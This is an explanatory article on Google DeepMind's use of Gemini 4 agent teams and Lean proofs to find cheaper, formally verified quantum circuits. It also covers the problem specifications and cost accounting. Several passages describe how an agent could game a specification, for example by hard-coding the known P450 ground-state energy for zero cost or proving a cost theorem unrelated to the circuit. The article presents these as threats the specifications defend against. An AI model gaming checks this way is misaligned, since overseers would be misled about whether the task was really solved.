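# How Google DeepMind organized Gemini 4 agent teams to search for quantum algorithms

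## Quantum circuits, what they cost, and the November 2026 project

A quantum algorithm is a procedure for a quantum computer, a machine that stores and processes information in quantum-mechanical states. Researchers expect these machines to work out how molecules and materials behave in cases that ordinary computers cannot handle. But the known algorithms for such tasks are extremely long, and specialists have spent years shortening them by hand. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Google Quantum AI, its quantum computing group, described a way to give much of that work to AI agents. These are language models that use software tools to work through a task over many steps. Teams of agents redesigned quantum algorithms and wrote computer-checked proofs that each new version was correct and that its stated resource requirements were accurate. In *Discovering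 formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) reported savings on five problems, the largest being a 290-fold reduction in the resources needed for a common arithmetic routine.

### Qubits, gates and circuits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can also be in a superposition, a combination of the two that physicists write as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The complex numbers α and β are its amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the superposition. Engineers can build qubits from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light, according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026).

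A group of qubits has one amplitude for every string of zeros and ones that a measurement could give. Two qubits have four amplitudes, ten have 1,024, and n have 2ⁿ. A gate is a small operation on one, two or three qubits that changes these amplitudes, and a circuit is a list of gates in the order the machine applies them. Because amplitudes can be negative or complex, different routes to the same answer can reinforce each other or cancel out. In a good circuit, the routes to wrong answers cancel out, so the final measurement probably gives a right one.

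*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) explains why quantum circuits also need more resources than ordinary programs. An ordinary program can check an intermediate value and skip unnecessary steps. Because a quantum circuit's input may be a superposition of many values, the circuit must include the gates for every branch, which makes it larger. The computation must also be reversible, so the circuit cannot overwrite or discard a number it has finished with. A leftover value would stay entangled with the output, meaning the two would no longer have separate states, and this would spoil the interference.

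Intermediate results therefore go into ancillas, which are extra qubits that serve as workspace. An ancilla starts in a known state, normally |0⟩, and the circuit has to return it to that state. This is called "uncomputing". It often means running part of the calculation backwards, and it can add many gates. These circuits commonly use the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit only if two others are both 1 and so acts as a reversible AND. In the published circuit that the agents had to beat for the arcsine function, one block uses 17,304 Toffoli gates to compute its result and the same number again to uncompute the intermediate results.

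### Error correction and the price of a T gate

Small disturbances alter the amplitudes of real qubits, and over the billions of gates in a serious calculation the errors would make the answer useless. Error correction protects the information in one qubit by spreading it over many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures whether groups of physical qubits are still consistent with each other, which shows where an error has occurred without disturbing the information. The protected qubit is called a logical qubit, and all qubit counts for the project's circuits refer to logical qubits.

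On logical qubits, Clifford gates take far fewer resources than other gates. They include the bit flip, the Hadamard gate (which turns |0⟩ into an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩) and the CNOT gate (which flips one qubit if another is 1). Clifford gates are not enough by themselves, because an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that starts with every qubit at 0 and uses only these gates. A circuit also needs a gate from outside the set, usually the T gate, which multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by e^(iπ/4), an eighth of a full turn, and leaves the amplitude of |0⟩ unchanged.

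On the kind of machine that Shirobokov and colleagues assume, control software can record a Clifford gate instead of physically applying it, or absorb it into a later measurement. To apply a T gate, the machine must first prepare a special resource, a "magic state", to very high accuracy, and applying the gate uses up that state. Preparing magic states accounts for most of the overhead of error correction, so the researchers count T gates and leave Clifford gates out of the total. They count a Toffoli gate as four T gates, relying on a known trick that erases a temporary AND by measurement without using any more T gates.

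That leaves two things to economize on, T gates and qubits, and a designer can often trade one for the other. Extra workspace makes it possible to keep a result instead of computing it again, while a circuit short of qubits has to recompute. To compare designs with a single number, Shirobokov and colleagues use the spacetime cost:

**Q·T = (peak number of logical qubits) × (number of T gates)**

Q is the largest number of logical qubits in use at any one time, including ancillas. If the machine consumes magic states at a fixed rate, T determines how long the circuit runs. Q determines how much of the machine the circuit occupies, so the product of Q and T measures the circuit's total use of the hardware over time. Using the product also discourages designs that add many qubits to save a few T gates, or many T gates to save a few qubits.

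The agents' final circuit for arcsine, for example, uses 100 qubits at its peak: 25 for the input, 25 for the output and 50 ancillas. It has 776 AND operations at four T gates each and another 594 single T gates, for a total of 3,698 T gates. Its spacetime cost is 100 × 3,698 = 369,800. The published circuit takes at least 245 qubits and 440,576 T gates, for a spacetime cost of about 108 million, or about 292 times as much.

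Q·T is a convention, and it suits some machines better than others. On hardware that can apply many T gates at the same time, or store idle qubits with little overhead, two circuits with the same Q·T might differ a lot in the resources they need. This matters less for the project's three scientific simulations, because each new circuit uses both fewer qubits and fewer T gates than its baseline, the earlier algorithm it is compared with. Any sensible weighting of the two would count that as an improvement, though its size would vary.

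### Simulating a physical system

Those three simulations all start from a system's Hamiltonian, H, which is the operator that represents the system's total energy. For a collection of electrons and nuclei, H adds up the kinetic energy of each particle and the electrical attraction or repulsion between each pair. H also determines how the system changes over time. Applying the operator e^(−iHt) to the system's starting state gives its state after a time t, in units where the reduced Planck constant equals 1.

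Simulating the system means building a circuit that reproduces its behavior on qubits, within a stated error. The qubits encode where the particles are or how fast they are moving. Running the circuit on a starting state leaves the qubits holding the state that the real particles would have reached a moment later. Measurements can then extract quantities such as the energy a particle has lost.

An ordinary computer that does this exactly has to store an amplitude for every possible joint arrangement of the particles, and the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of particles. For a quantum computer, the difficulty is the number of gates rather than storing the state. In one of the project's problems, the circuit stores a molecule with 47 nuclei and 187 electrons in 5,616 qubits, or 24 for each particle.

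Simulation circuits of this kind build up e^(−iHt) by repeating a block of operations called the walk step. Each repetition applies a scaled-down form of the Hamiltonian, H/λ, because a circuit can directly carry out only operations that keep the total probability at 1, and H is not generally one of them. Designers get around this by writing H as a weighted sum of operations that do qualify, and λ (lambda) is the sum of the absolute weights. The T count is roughly the number of walk steps, which grows in proportion to λt, multiplied by the number of T gates in each step. A designer can lower the T count by writing H in a way that gives a smaller λ or by using fewer T gates in each step, but sometimes a change that helps with one makes the other worse.

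The Hamiltonian also determines the energies a system can have. In a state of definite energy, only the phase of the amplitudes changes over time, at a rate set by the energy. The quantum phase estimation algorithm estimates that rate. Chemists care about these energies because small differences between them can determine how a molecule reacts.

### Why testing fails, and what Lean does instead

A programmer can test an ordinary program by running it, but this is not yet possible for a large quantum circuit. Anthropic notes that existing quantum computers have hundreds to thousands of qubits. These are noisy physical qubits, and a single logical qubit would require many of them. An ordinary computer can't simulate the circuit either. The project's fusion circuit uses 4,338 logical qubits, and describing the general state of that many qubits takes 2 to the power 4,338 values, a number with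 more than 1,300 digits. One can run a small version of a circuit, but a design that works for three particles may still contain a mistake that only appears with two hundred.

This has limited what automated design could attempt. Gu and colleagues point out that conventional circuit optimizers typically stick to a fixed list of rewrites that preserve what the circuit does. This is safe but rules out very different designs. Gu and colleagues instead had language models propose circuits freely while a separate evaluator verified and scored each one. They worked on eight building blocks, such as numerical functions and modular arithmetic, and reduced both the Toffoli count and the number of qubits in seven of them. Testing candidates numerically is fast, but Shirobokov and colleagues argue that it limits a search to circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate. These include some arithmetic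 circuits but not a full simulation of a molecule.

A mathematical proof does not require anyone to run the circuit. Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant in which a person or an AI system can write a mathematical statement and its proof. A small core program checks that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. One example on Lean's home page is the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. One line states the theorem and a few more prove it. The proof covers all of these numbers, which no one could check one by one because there are infinitely many.

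Similarly, a proof about a circuit treats gates as mathematical objects and derives what they do to every permitted input from the circuit's structure, without listing 2ⁿ amplitudes. The number of T gates can also be proved, because it follows from the circuit's definition. Lean's core checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so if a language model produces an argument that looks right but is wrong, Lean will reject it. Lean cannot check whether a theorem matches what its writers meant, so people still have to get the statement right.

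### The project and its results

The paper has 25 authors: 15 at Google DeepMind, seven at Google Quantum AI and three research consultants on assignment at Google. The first version is dated 9 November 2026, and a revised version followed on 17 November. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) announced the work on Google DeepMind's website on 23 November in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. Faisal (2026) reported in *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper* that the agents ran on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's Gemini 4 language models. Google DeepMind also put its Lean library for quantum programs, the problem statements and the verified solutions on GitHub, where anyone can download them and repeat the checks.

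A search begins when researchers write a specification, a Lean file that states what the circuit must do and how to count its cost. Each researcher then launches a team of agents and chooses its structure, from a single agent to a hierarchy with separate agents for subroutines and proofs. The agents try out circuits, attempt to prove them correct, read Lean's error messages and try again. A separate program, the external verifier, rechecks every submission against the original specification, so a team cannot succeed by changing the specification. Verified circuits, reusable pieces of proof and notes on failed ideas go into a shared wiki, where other teams can build on them. Every four hours, agents from different teams also meet in a conference, a forum session where they discuss ideas not yet proved.

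The researchers chose five problems:

- **Arcsine** is a piece of arithmetic, here on 25-bit numbers, that many quantum algorithms use to load data into a quantum state.
- **Stopping power** is the rate at which hydrogen fuel absorbs energy from the alpha particles that fusion produces. The circuit follows one alpha particle and 218 electrons among 216 fixed protons.
- **The photochemistry problem** follows the electrons and nuclei of a light-sensitive molecule for one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second.
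- **Cytochrome P450** is a family of enzymes that break down most human medicines. The circuit estimates the lowest energies of a short-lived form of the enzyme.
- **Parallel search** looks for marked items in an unsorted list by making several queries at once. Its cost is the expected number of rounds of queries, and T gates do not enter into it.

| Problem | Baseline cost | New cost | Reduction |
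|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | 290× |
| Fusion stopping power | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8× |
| Photochemistry | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22× |
| Cytochrome P450 | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49× |
| Parallel search | varies with the setting | varies with the setting | up to 2.57× |

The costs in the first four rows are values of Q·T, and the baselines are published algorithms, some of which the researchers first improved. Two of the reductions are larger than in the first version of the paper, whose abstract gave 1.4× for parallel search and 11× for fusion. The 2.57× gain is the best result over 121 combinations of list and query settings and applies to finding all the marked items. For finding any one of them, the gain is at most 1.22×.

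Most of the saving in the fusion simulation came from using fewer T gates. By Faisal's account, the number of logical qubits fell from 5,650 to 4,338, a factor of only 1.3. For the product of qubits and T gates to fall 11.8-fold, the T count must have dropped about ninefold, to roughly a hundred billion. The saving was more evenly split in the cytochrome P450 circuit, where the number of qubits fell from 481 to 333, a factor of 1.4, and the T count fell by a factor of about 1.7.

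## The problem specification researchers write before a search

Shirobokov and colleagues begin each search with a specification, a Lean file containing two theorems that nobody has proved yet. The correctness theorem states that a program does a certain job, and the cost theorem states the resources it needs to run. The program does not exist yet either. The file fills these gaps with "sorry", a keyword that Lean accepts in place of a missing definition or proof, with a warning that the file is unfinished.

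The agents must replace every `sorry` by supplying the circuit, the number of ancillas it uses, a figure for its cost, and proofs of the two theorems. The rest of the file stays as the researchers wrote it, including the definition of the job, the permitted error and the rule for counting cost.

Suppose, for example, that the task is to swap the states of two qubits using only CNOT gates, each with a cost of 1. Three CNOTs in a row, with the control and target of the middle one reversed, perform the swap. An agent could enter that circuit with zero ancillas and a cost of 3, and prove both the correctness theorem and the cost theorem. If it entered a cost of 2 for the same circuit, the cost theorem would be false, so no proof of it could exist. If it deleted a gate to bring the cost down to 2, the correctness theorem would be false instead.

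The agents also receive a prompt, but it only tells them in general terms to lower the cost. A model can misread the prompt's ordinary language, and the prompt provides no way to reject a bad answer. A test suite can reject one, but it covers only some inputs, whereas a correctness theorem covers them all. A numerical score ranks candidates without establishing that any of them works. Agents make numerical estimates during a search to decide what to try next, but a lower cost counts as a result only when they have proved both that cost and the circuit's correctness.

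Researchers also decide how to measure the resources an algorithm uses. The project's Lean library counts each type of gate separately, so a specification can choose how much weight to give each type. Four of the five specifications measure Q·T at a fixed problem size. The one for parallel search counts only rounds of queries, and its theorem about that count has to hold for all sufficiently long lists. In the three scientific simulations, some gates depend on the result of a measurement partway through the circuit, and the specifications count the resources for the outcome that uses the most.

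### The specification for fusion stopping power

The file for the fusion problem shows how much physics researchers have to specify. The model is a cube of hydrogen fuel about 13.4 Bohr radii (0.7 nanometers) on each side. A particle that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. The cube contains 216 protons, one alpha particle, and 218 electrons, so its total charge is zero.

The qubits store the momentum of every moving particle. Each of the 218 electrons has three momentum coordinates, and each coordinate takes six qubits, one for the sign and five for the size, which gives whole numbers from −31 to 31. The alpha particle moves much faster and has eight qubits per coordinate. The total is 3 × (218 × 6 + 8) = 3,948 qubits, not counting workspace. The protons need no qubits because their positions are ordinary numbers used to build the circuit. Storing a sign and a size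 allows both +0 and −0, so the specification excludes −0.

Next comes the Hamiltonian, H, written out in full. The protons enter it only through the forces they exert on the other particles, because they do not move. The circuit has to reproduce e^(−iHt), the change that H causes over a time t. In simplified notation, the condition is:

**‖ W(|ψ⟩ ⊗ |0…0⟩) − e^(iφ) (e^(−iHt)|ψ⟩) ⊗ |0…0⟩ ‖ ≤ 0.01**

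Here |ψ⟩ is the starting state of the particles, |0…0⟩ is the state of the ancillas, and ⊗ combines the two into one joint state. W is the operation the circuit performs on both. The factor e^(iφ) allows for an overall phase, which no measurement can detect. The double bars denote the length of the difference between the circuit's output state and the ideal one. If that length is at most 0.01, the probability of any measurement result differs from the ideal by at most one percentage point.

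The ideal state on the right has every ancilla back at 0, so the inequality also limits how far the ancillas may be from clean. The square of the total error is the sum of two squares, one for the error in the particles' state and one for the part of the output whose ancillas did not return to 0. A circuit that simulated the particles perfectly but left its ancillas full of intermediate results would fail. The photochemistry specification uses the same inequality, which is stricter than the published estimate because that estimate bounded only the error in the part of the output with clean ancillas. Counting both parts, Shirobokov and colleagues calculate that the published circuit is guaranteed only to come within about 0.041 of the ideal, four times the error they allowed the agents.

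W is still a mathematical operation, not a list of gates. The actual program includes measurements, whose results are random, and later gates that depend on those results. The specification therefore also requires that whenever the ancillas start at 0, running the program has exactly the effect of W, whatever the measurement results.

The library has a compact definition of this kind of exact agreement for a subroutine. For every yes-or-no measurement of the output, the chance of finding clean ancillas and a "yes" after the program runs must be at least as high as the chance of a "yes" after the intended operation. Setting a minimum is enough to guarantee an exact match because the rule also applies to the measurement with "yes" and "no" exchanged. The two minimums add up to 1, and the program's two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so each must equal its minimum.

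The theorem covers every placement of the 216 protons, every permitted starting momentum of the alpha particle, every division of the electrons into the two spin directions, and evolution times of 1 to 10 atomic units (one unit is about 0.024 femtoseconds). The agents therefore have to supply a general method for building circuits and a proof that covers every circuit the method can produce.

The cost function is based on how physicists would use the result. To find how quickly the alpha particle loses energy, they would run the simulation 50 times at each of the ten evolution times. The specification adds up the cost of all 500 runs, and the paper divides the total by 500 to report an average per run. The total leaves out the cost of preparing the starting state and reading out the answer, which the researchers consider negligible. Every ancilla must start each run at 0, so a circuit can't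 reuse helpful states from an earlier run, and the total includes the cost of making any special state it needs.

The clause that most affects the search specifies which starting states count. Electrons of the same spin are indistinguishable, and their joint state must be antisymmetric, meaning that exchanging any two of them reverses the sign of every amplitude. Two such electrons can therefore never be in the same place. Exchanging them there would change nothing, so the amplitude would have to equal its own negative, and only 0 does. Since electrons have two spin directions, any point in space can hold at most two of them.

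The qubits have no such restriction. They could hold a state with fifty electrons at one point, and a circuit that had to work for every qubit state would have to treat that case correctly. The fusion specification requires correctness only for antisymmetric states, and the agents made use of this. Their final circuit calculates the interaction correctly for up to two electrons at a point but not for three or more, and it comes with a proof that these larger groups never occur.

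### Cytochrome P450 and the answer written in advance

Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, comes with a warning that Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning, so people have to. An agent could exploit a mismatch in a specification by proving a theorem that is easier than the researchers intended, without solving the problem.

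Cytochrome P450 was the hardest of the simulations to protect against this. In the other two, the circuit has to transform a quantum state, and a circuit that does nothing gives the wrong state. For P450 the output is an energy, and anyone who already knows its value can produce it without a quantum computer.

The model describes 63 electrons that can occupy 58 orbitals, the regions around atoms where electrons can be. It takes 116 qubits, two for each orbital. The circuit receives an eigenstate, a state with one definite energy E, and performs phase estimation. At the end, the machine measures a register of b qubits and obtains a whole number y between 0 and 2^b − 1. A fixed formula, the decoder, turns y into an energy:

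**Ê(y) = E_off + s · |cos(πy / 2^b)|**

The agents choose b, E_off and s along with the circuit. They need this freedom because different methods of phase estimation shift and scale the energy differently, and the formula fits the two main ones. But if the specification asked only for the ground-state energy, E₀, which is the lowest the system can have, an agent could get the right answer without computing it. It could set s to 0, so that the measurement result no longer mattered, and set E_off close enough to E₀. The decoder would then be right every time, even with no gates in the circuit, and no real algorithm could beat its T count and spacetime cost of 0.

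Ordinary computers can also compute E₀. Shirobokov and colleagues note that classical calculations on graphics processors now converge for this 58-orbital model. Keeping E₀ secret would therefore not have been a reliable defense.

The researchers solved this by requiring the same circuit and decoder to work for every eigenstate with an energy up to 0.1 hartree above the ground state. A hartree is the standard unit of energy in quantum chemistry, equal to about 27.2 electronvolts. The permitted error is 1 millihartree, or a thousandth of a hartree. It is a root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the estimate and the true energy, with each possible estimate weighted by its probability.

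E_top is the upper end of the window, E₀ + 0.1 hartree. The specification replaces any energy above E_top, whether estimated or true, with E_top. The estimate for a state inside the window must be accurate to within 1 millihartree, while the estimate for a state above the window only has to avoid being noticeably below E_top.

Now take any circuit that ignores its input. It may still produce random results, but their probabilities are the same whichever state it receives. Let X be its estimate, with anything above E_top reduced to E_top. To pass, the circuit has to meet two conditions:

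1. When the input is the ground state, the root-mean-square distance between X and E₀ must be at most 1 millihartree.
2. When the input is a state above the window, the root-mean-square distance between X and E_top must be at most 1 millihartree.

Because the circuit ignores its input, X follows the same distribution in both conditions. Root-mean-square distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from E₀ to E_top is at most the distance from E₀ to X plus the distance from X to E_top. If both conditions held, E₀ and E_top would be at most 2 millihartree apart. They are 100 millihartree apart, so the circuit fails. Its best strategy is to always answer with the midpoint of the window, which is wrong by 50 millihartree at each end, 50 times the permitted error.

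This argument rules out circuits that ignore the input completely. A circuit that made some use of the input, such as sorting states into "low" and "high" and giving one stored answer for each, would pass the two conditions above. But it would fail for states in between, because the specification requires a correct answer for every eigenstate in the window.

This protection increases the computation required by only 0.85% when the published ground-state estimate is extended to cover the whole window, because phase estimation already works for more than one energy.

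### How a specification limits what agents can find

The five specifications differ in how much they demand:

| Problem | What the program must produce | Inputs it must handle | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine | arcsine of y, added to the output register | all 16,777,217 values of y from −1 to 1 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Parallel search | one marked item, or all of them | every set of marked items of a known size | none |
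| Fusion stopping power | the particles' state after 1 to 10 atomic units of time | states that obey electron exchange symmetry | 0.01 |
| Photochemistry | the particles' state after 1 femtosecond | every state the qubits can hold | 0.01 |
| Cytochrome P450 | an estimate of the energy | every eigenstate, with full accuracy up to 0.1 hartree above the lowest | 1 millihartree |

The photochemistry problem has 187 electrons, which obey the same exchange symmetry as those in the fusion problem. However, its specification requires a correct result for every state of the qubits, including states that no real molecule could be in, such as one with all 187 electrons at a single point. The researchers wrote it this way to allow a fair comparison with the published algorithm, which also works for every state. As a result, the agents could not use the two-electrons-per-point argument that helped so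 much in the fusion problem. A circuit that relied on it would give wrong results for some of the required states, so its correctness theorem would be false.

It is hard to tell how much further the agents could have reduced the spacetime cost without this requirement. They still reduced it by a factor of 8.22, so a strict specification does not prevent large reductions. But Shirobokov and colleagues give the requirement as an example of how the choice of specification limited the search. A researcher who wanted a useful simulation with the lowest spacetime cost, rather than the fairest comparison, would probably drop the requirement.

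The P450 specification has a different restriction. Describing how electrons in 58 orbitals repel one another requires a table with four indices and more than 11 million entries, far too many to load into a circuit directly, so chemists approximate the table with a more compact formula called a factorization. The specification uses a sum of 126 squares built from 261 lists of orbital weights. The choice of factorization affects both λ, which sets the number of walk steps, and the amount of data each step must load. Better factorizations have produced much of the recent progress on this kind of problem.

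The researchers fixed every number in the factorization, so the agents could not submit a better one. They did this to measure improvements to the quantum circuit separately from improvements to the approximation, which is a problem for ordinary computers. The 2.49-fold saving therefore comes from a better circuit for the same Hamiltonian. This restriction may partly explain why P450 has the smallest gain of the three simulations.

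The decoder is also a restriction, though a looser one. It suits the two established ways of estimating energies from a phase, but it would not fit a new method that produced its answer in another form.

Meeting the P450 specification would also not be enough to determine which of the enzyme's closely spaced spin states has the lowest energy, which is the main question for chemists. The window is wide enough to include the quartet and sextet states, which are about 75 millihartree apart. But the doublet and the quartet differ by less than 1 millihartree, so an estimate with an error of 1 millihartree cannot reliably separate them. Greater precision alone would not solve this, because the orbitals left out of the model shift the energies by more than that gap. The researchers kept the model and the tolerance because earlier resource estimates use them, and they expect the circuit improvements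 to carry over to larger models that could identify the lowest-energy state.

A specification can also leave out work that a complete calculation requires. The P450 circuit starts from an exact eigenstate, but in practice chemists can prepare only an approximation to one. If a measurement would find the approximate state to be the ground state with probability p, they need an average of 1/p runs to obtain the ground-state energy, or ten runs at a probability of 10%, and they have to prepare the state again for each run. Earlier estimates also leave out this work, so the comparison with them is unaffected, but a complete calculation would take more computation than the reported figure.

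In parallel search, the score counts only queries, so an agent could put an enormous computation between two queries without making its score worse. Leaving out that computation is reasonable if queries take up nearly all the running time, as the problem assumes. None of the specifications covers the layout of a real machine, such as which error-correcting code it uses or how it moves information between distant qubits. Shirobokov and colleagues propose adding these details in future so that agents could design an algorithm and its hardware layout together.

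## How Lean checks a circuit's correctness and cost

Lean has no built-in concept of a qubit, so proving the two theorems in a specification requires additional definitions and rules. Lean's main mathematics library provides matrices and vector spaces, and a physics library provides basic objects such as quantum states. Shirobokov and colleagues added a small programming language for quantum programs, rules for proving what a program does, and rules for counting the resources it uses.

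Programs in this language act on a register of qubits and on ordinary whole-number variables. A program can reset the register, apply gates, or measure qubits and store the result in a variable. It can then use that variable to choose the next gates or decide whether to repeat a step. In *QEDIA*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built another Lean library for programs that combine quantum and ordinary computation. They note that in practical quantum programs, ordinary data determine which quantum operations run, and measurement results determine what the ordinary computation does next.

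### Conditions before and after a program

The rules for proving what a program does are a form of Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare introduced for ordinary programs in 1969. A statement in this logic consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} means that if x is 3 before the program adds 1 to it, x will be 4 afterwards. The project's version adapts a quantum Hoare logic that Feng and Ying published in 2021.

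In an ordinary program, a condition such as "x = 3" is either true or false, but a qubit can partly satisfy a condition. If a qubit is in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, a measurement would give 1 with probability |β|². The library uses this probability as the degree to which the state satisfies the condition "the qubit is 1". The degree is 0 for a qubit in |0⟩, 1 for a qubit in |1⟩, and between 0 and 1 for a superposition of the two.

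Formally, a condition is a matrix M, and a state |ψ⟩ satisfies it to the degree ⟨ψ|M|ψ⟩, which must lie between 0 and 1 for every state. For "the qubit is 1", M is |1⟩⟨1|, the two-by-two matrix with a 1 in the bottom right corner and 0 everywhere else. If the program also has ordinary variables, the condition has one matrix for each setting of the variables, and the library averages over the settings, weighted by probability.

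The statement {A} P {B} then means that, for every starting state:

**satisfaction of A before running P ≤ satisfaction of B after running P**

A state that fully satisfies A must therefore lead to a state that fully satisfies B. If the starting state satisfies A to degree 0.7, the final state must satisfy B to degree at least 0.7. This makes it possible to specify exactly what an algorithm guarantees, even when it succeeds only some of the time.

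The program also has to finish. If it has a 10% chance of running forever, those runs add nothing toward satisfying B. Logicians call this standard total correctness. A weaker standard, partial correctness, has no requirements for runs that never end, so an agent could meet any specification with an endless loop. Ren and colleagues proved their rules valid for both standards, but the Google library uses only total correctness.

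### Working backwards through a program

A proof goes backward through the program from the postcondition, one command at a time. For each command, it derives the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that guarantees what must hold afterwards.

Suppose the program is a single bit flip, X, which exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩, and the qubit has to end in state 1. It must then start in state 0. In matrix form, the rule for a gate is to multiply the condition by the gate on one side and by its inverse on the other. The bit flip is its own inverse, so the calculation is:

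**X |1⟩⟨1| X = |0⟩⟨0|**

The matrix on the right is the condition "the qubit is 0". The rule also gives the right answer for superpositions. A qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ satisfies "the qubit is 0" to the degree |α|². The flip turns this state into β|0⟩ + α|1⟩, and measuring the new state gives 1 with probability |α|², the same number.

If the program applies a Hadamard gate before the flip, going back through the flip still gives "the qubit is 0". Going back through the Hadamard gate then gives "the qubit is in the equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩", because the gate turns that state into |0⟩. A qubit that starts in |0⟩ satisfies this condition to degree 1/2, so the program has a 50% chance of ending with the qubit in state 1.

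If the program contains a measurement, the proof finds a condition for each possible result and adds the conditions together. For example, a program might measure a qubit and flip it if the result is 0, again with the aim of ending in state 1. The qubit must be in state 1 after a result of 1, and in state 0 after a result of 0 so that the flip puts it in state 1. A measurement always leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so one of these conditions always holds. They add up to |0⟩⟨0| + |1⟩⟨1|, the identity matrix, which every state satisfies to the degree 1, so the program works for any starting state.

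Loops are harder because they may repeat any number of times. The library works out the condition for at most one pass, then for at most two, and so on. Allowing more passes never lowers the chance of finishing with the right result, so these conditions approach a limit, which is the loop's weakest precondition. If a loop repeats a step until it succeeds, and each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of success within n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This approaches 1 as n grows if p is greater than 0.

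Lean already had tools that automate this backward reasoning for ordinary programs, but they require every set of conditions to have a least upper bound, the most demanding condition that still covers all the others. Sets of quantum conditions do not always have one, even for a single qubit. Loops only require that every steadily increasing sequence of conditions has a limit, which is true of quantum conditions, so the researchers wrote their own version from scratch. They also proved in Lean that the backward calculation always exactly matches what the program does when run forwards.

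For a circuit with thousands of qubits, teams build the proof from subroutines instead of writing out these matrices. Once a team has proved that a subroutine performs a certain operation and cleans up its ancillas, the rest of the proof can treat the subroutine as a single step. The proof must also account for the combined error. The cytochrome P450 circuit prepares some of its internal states only approximately, which changes the Hamiltonian it uses by at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ hartree. The proof adds this to the error from phase estimation and shows that the total stays within the permitted 1 millihartree.

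### Two ways to count cost

The library represents a circuit as a list of gates of nine types, including the T gate, the Toffoli gate and several Clifford gates. Lean counts the gates of each type. Where a measurement result determines which gates come next, Lean uses the larger of the two counts. For example, if one result leads to ten T gates and the other to four, Lean counts ten. The total is therefore an upper limit for every run.

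Because of this rule, erasing a temporary AND adds nothing to the T count. Suppose an ancilla holds the AND of two qubits, a and b. The circuit applies a Hadamard gate to the ancilla and measures it. If the result is 0, the ancilla is already 0 and nothing else has changed. If the result is 1, the amplitudes for which a and b are both 1 have the wrong sign. A CZ gate on a and b corrects the sign, and a bit flip returns the ancilla to 0. The Hadamard, CZ and bit flip are all Clifford gates, so the T count is zero for either result.

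For a loop with no maximum number of passes, the most expensive case has no limit, so the library has a second method, which finds the average cost. A researcher sets a price for each type of command, and the library multiplies it by the probability that the program reaches that command. Take a loop in which each try costs c and succeeds with probability p. The first try always happens, the second happens with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The average cost is:

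**c × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = c / p**

The loop therefore needs 1/p tries on average, which is two if p is 1/2 and ten if p is 1/10.

The two methods can give quite different answers for the same program. One program that Ren and colleagues verified applies a difficult gate by repeating an easier circuit until it works, up to N times. Each attempt works with probability 3/4, and they proved that the program succeeds with probability at least 1 − 4⁻ᴺ, which is 63/64 for a limit of three attempts. With that limit, the worst case is three attempts, but the average is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16, or about 1.3. In the Google project, the specification for parallel search uses the average, and the other four count gates in the branch that has the most.

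The cost theorem also has to be about the same circuit as the correctness theorem. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses the three-CNOT circuit for swapping two qubits to illustrate what can go wrong. An agent could prove that the circuit works and then "prove" its cost by showing that 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Both proofs would be valid, but the second would not refer to the circuit. The Google specifications prevent this because their cost function takes as input the circuit that the agent proved correct.

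### Other libraries for verifying quantum programs

Researchers had been verifying quantum programs for years before this project, mostly in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. In 2023, Peng and colleagues used SQIR, a Rocq library for quantum circuits, to verify an implementation of Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers, including an upper bound on the number of gates. *CoqQ* (Zhou, Barthe and colleagues, 2023) presents a quantum Hoare logic in Rocq that covers programs with loops and branches.

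QEDIA and Lean-QuantumAlg both appeared in October 2026, a few weeks before the Google paper. In both cases, AI agents wrote much of the library and the proofs. The main difference between all these libraries is in what they can prove about cost:

| Library | Proof assistant | Examples of verified programs | Cost proved for the same program |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQIR | Rocq | Shor's algorithm | gates and qubits of one circuit |
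| CoqQ | Rocq | Grover search, phase estimation | none |
| QEDIA | Lean | quantum Fourier transform, a simple Hamiltonian simulation | none |
| Lean-QuantumAlg | Lean | Grover search, attacks on RSA-2048 and P-256 encryption | gates, queries, qubits, quantum running time, ordinary memory and operations |
| Google's library | Lean | the five problems in the project | gates and qubits in the worst branch, or average cost |

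A search like Google's needs a library that can prove both that a new circuit works and that it uses fewer resources. Lean-QuantumAlg could support such a search. Its resource count is in one respect more complete than Google's, because it includes repeated runs and the ordinary computation that turns measurement results into an answer. None of the five Google specifications counts ordinary computation. However, Lean-QuantumAlg's limits on resource use apply to every possible run, whereas Google's library can also give the average use for a loop with no maximum length.

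Suresh, Courtney and colleagues (2026) took a more restrictive approach in *Formally verified harness for Shor's order finding algorithm with O(n²⁺ᵋ) gate cost*. In their open challenge, a person or an AI agent submits only a plan for breaking a large multiplication into smaller ones, and Lean checks that the plan meets a short list of conditions. The researchers have already proved that any plan meeting these conditions produces a correct circuit for the quantum part of Shor's algorithm. Contributors therefore don't have to prove the whole circuit correct, but they can change only one part of it. The Google agents could submit any circuit, but they had to supply a complete proof for each one.

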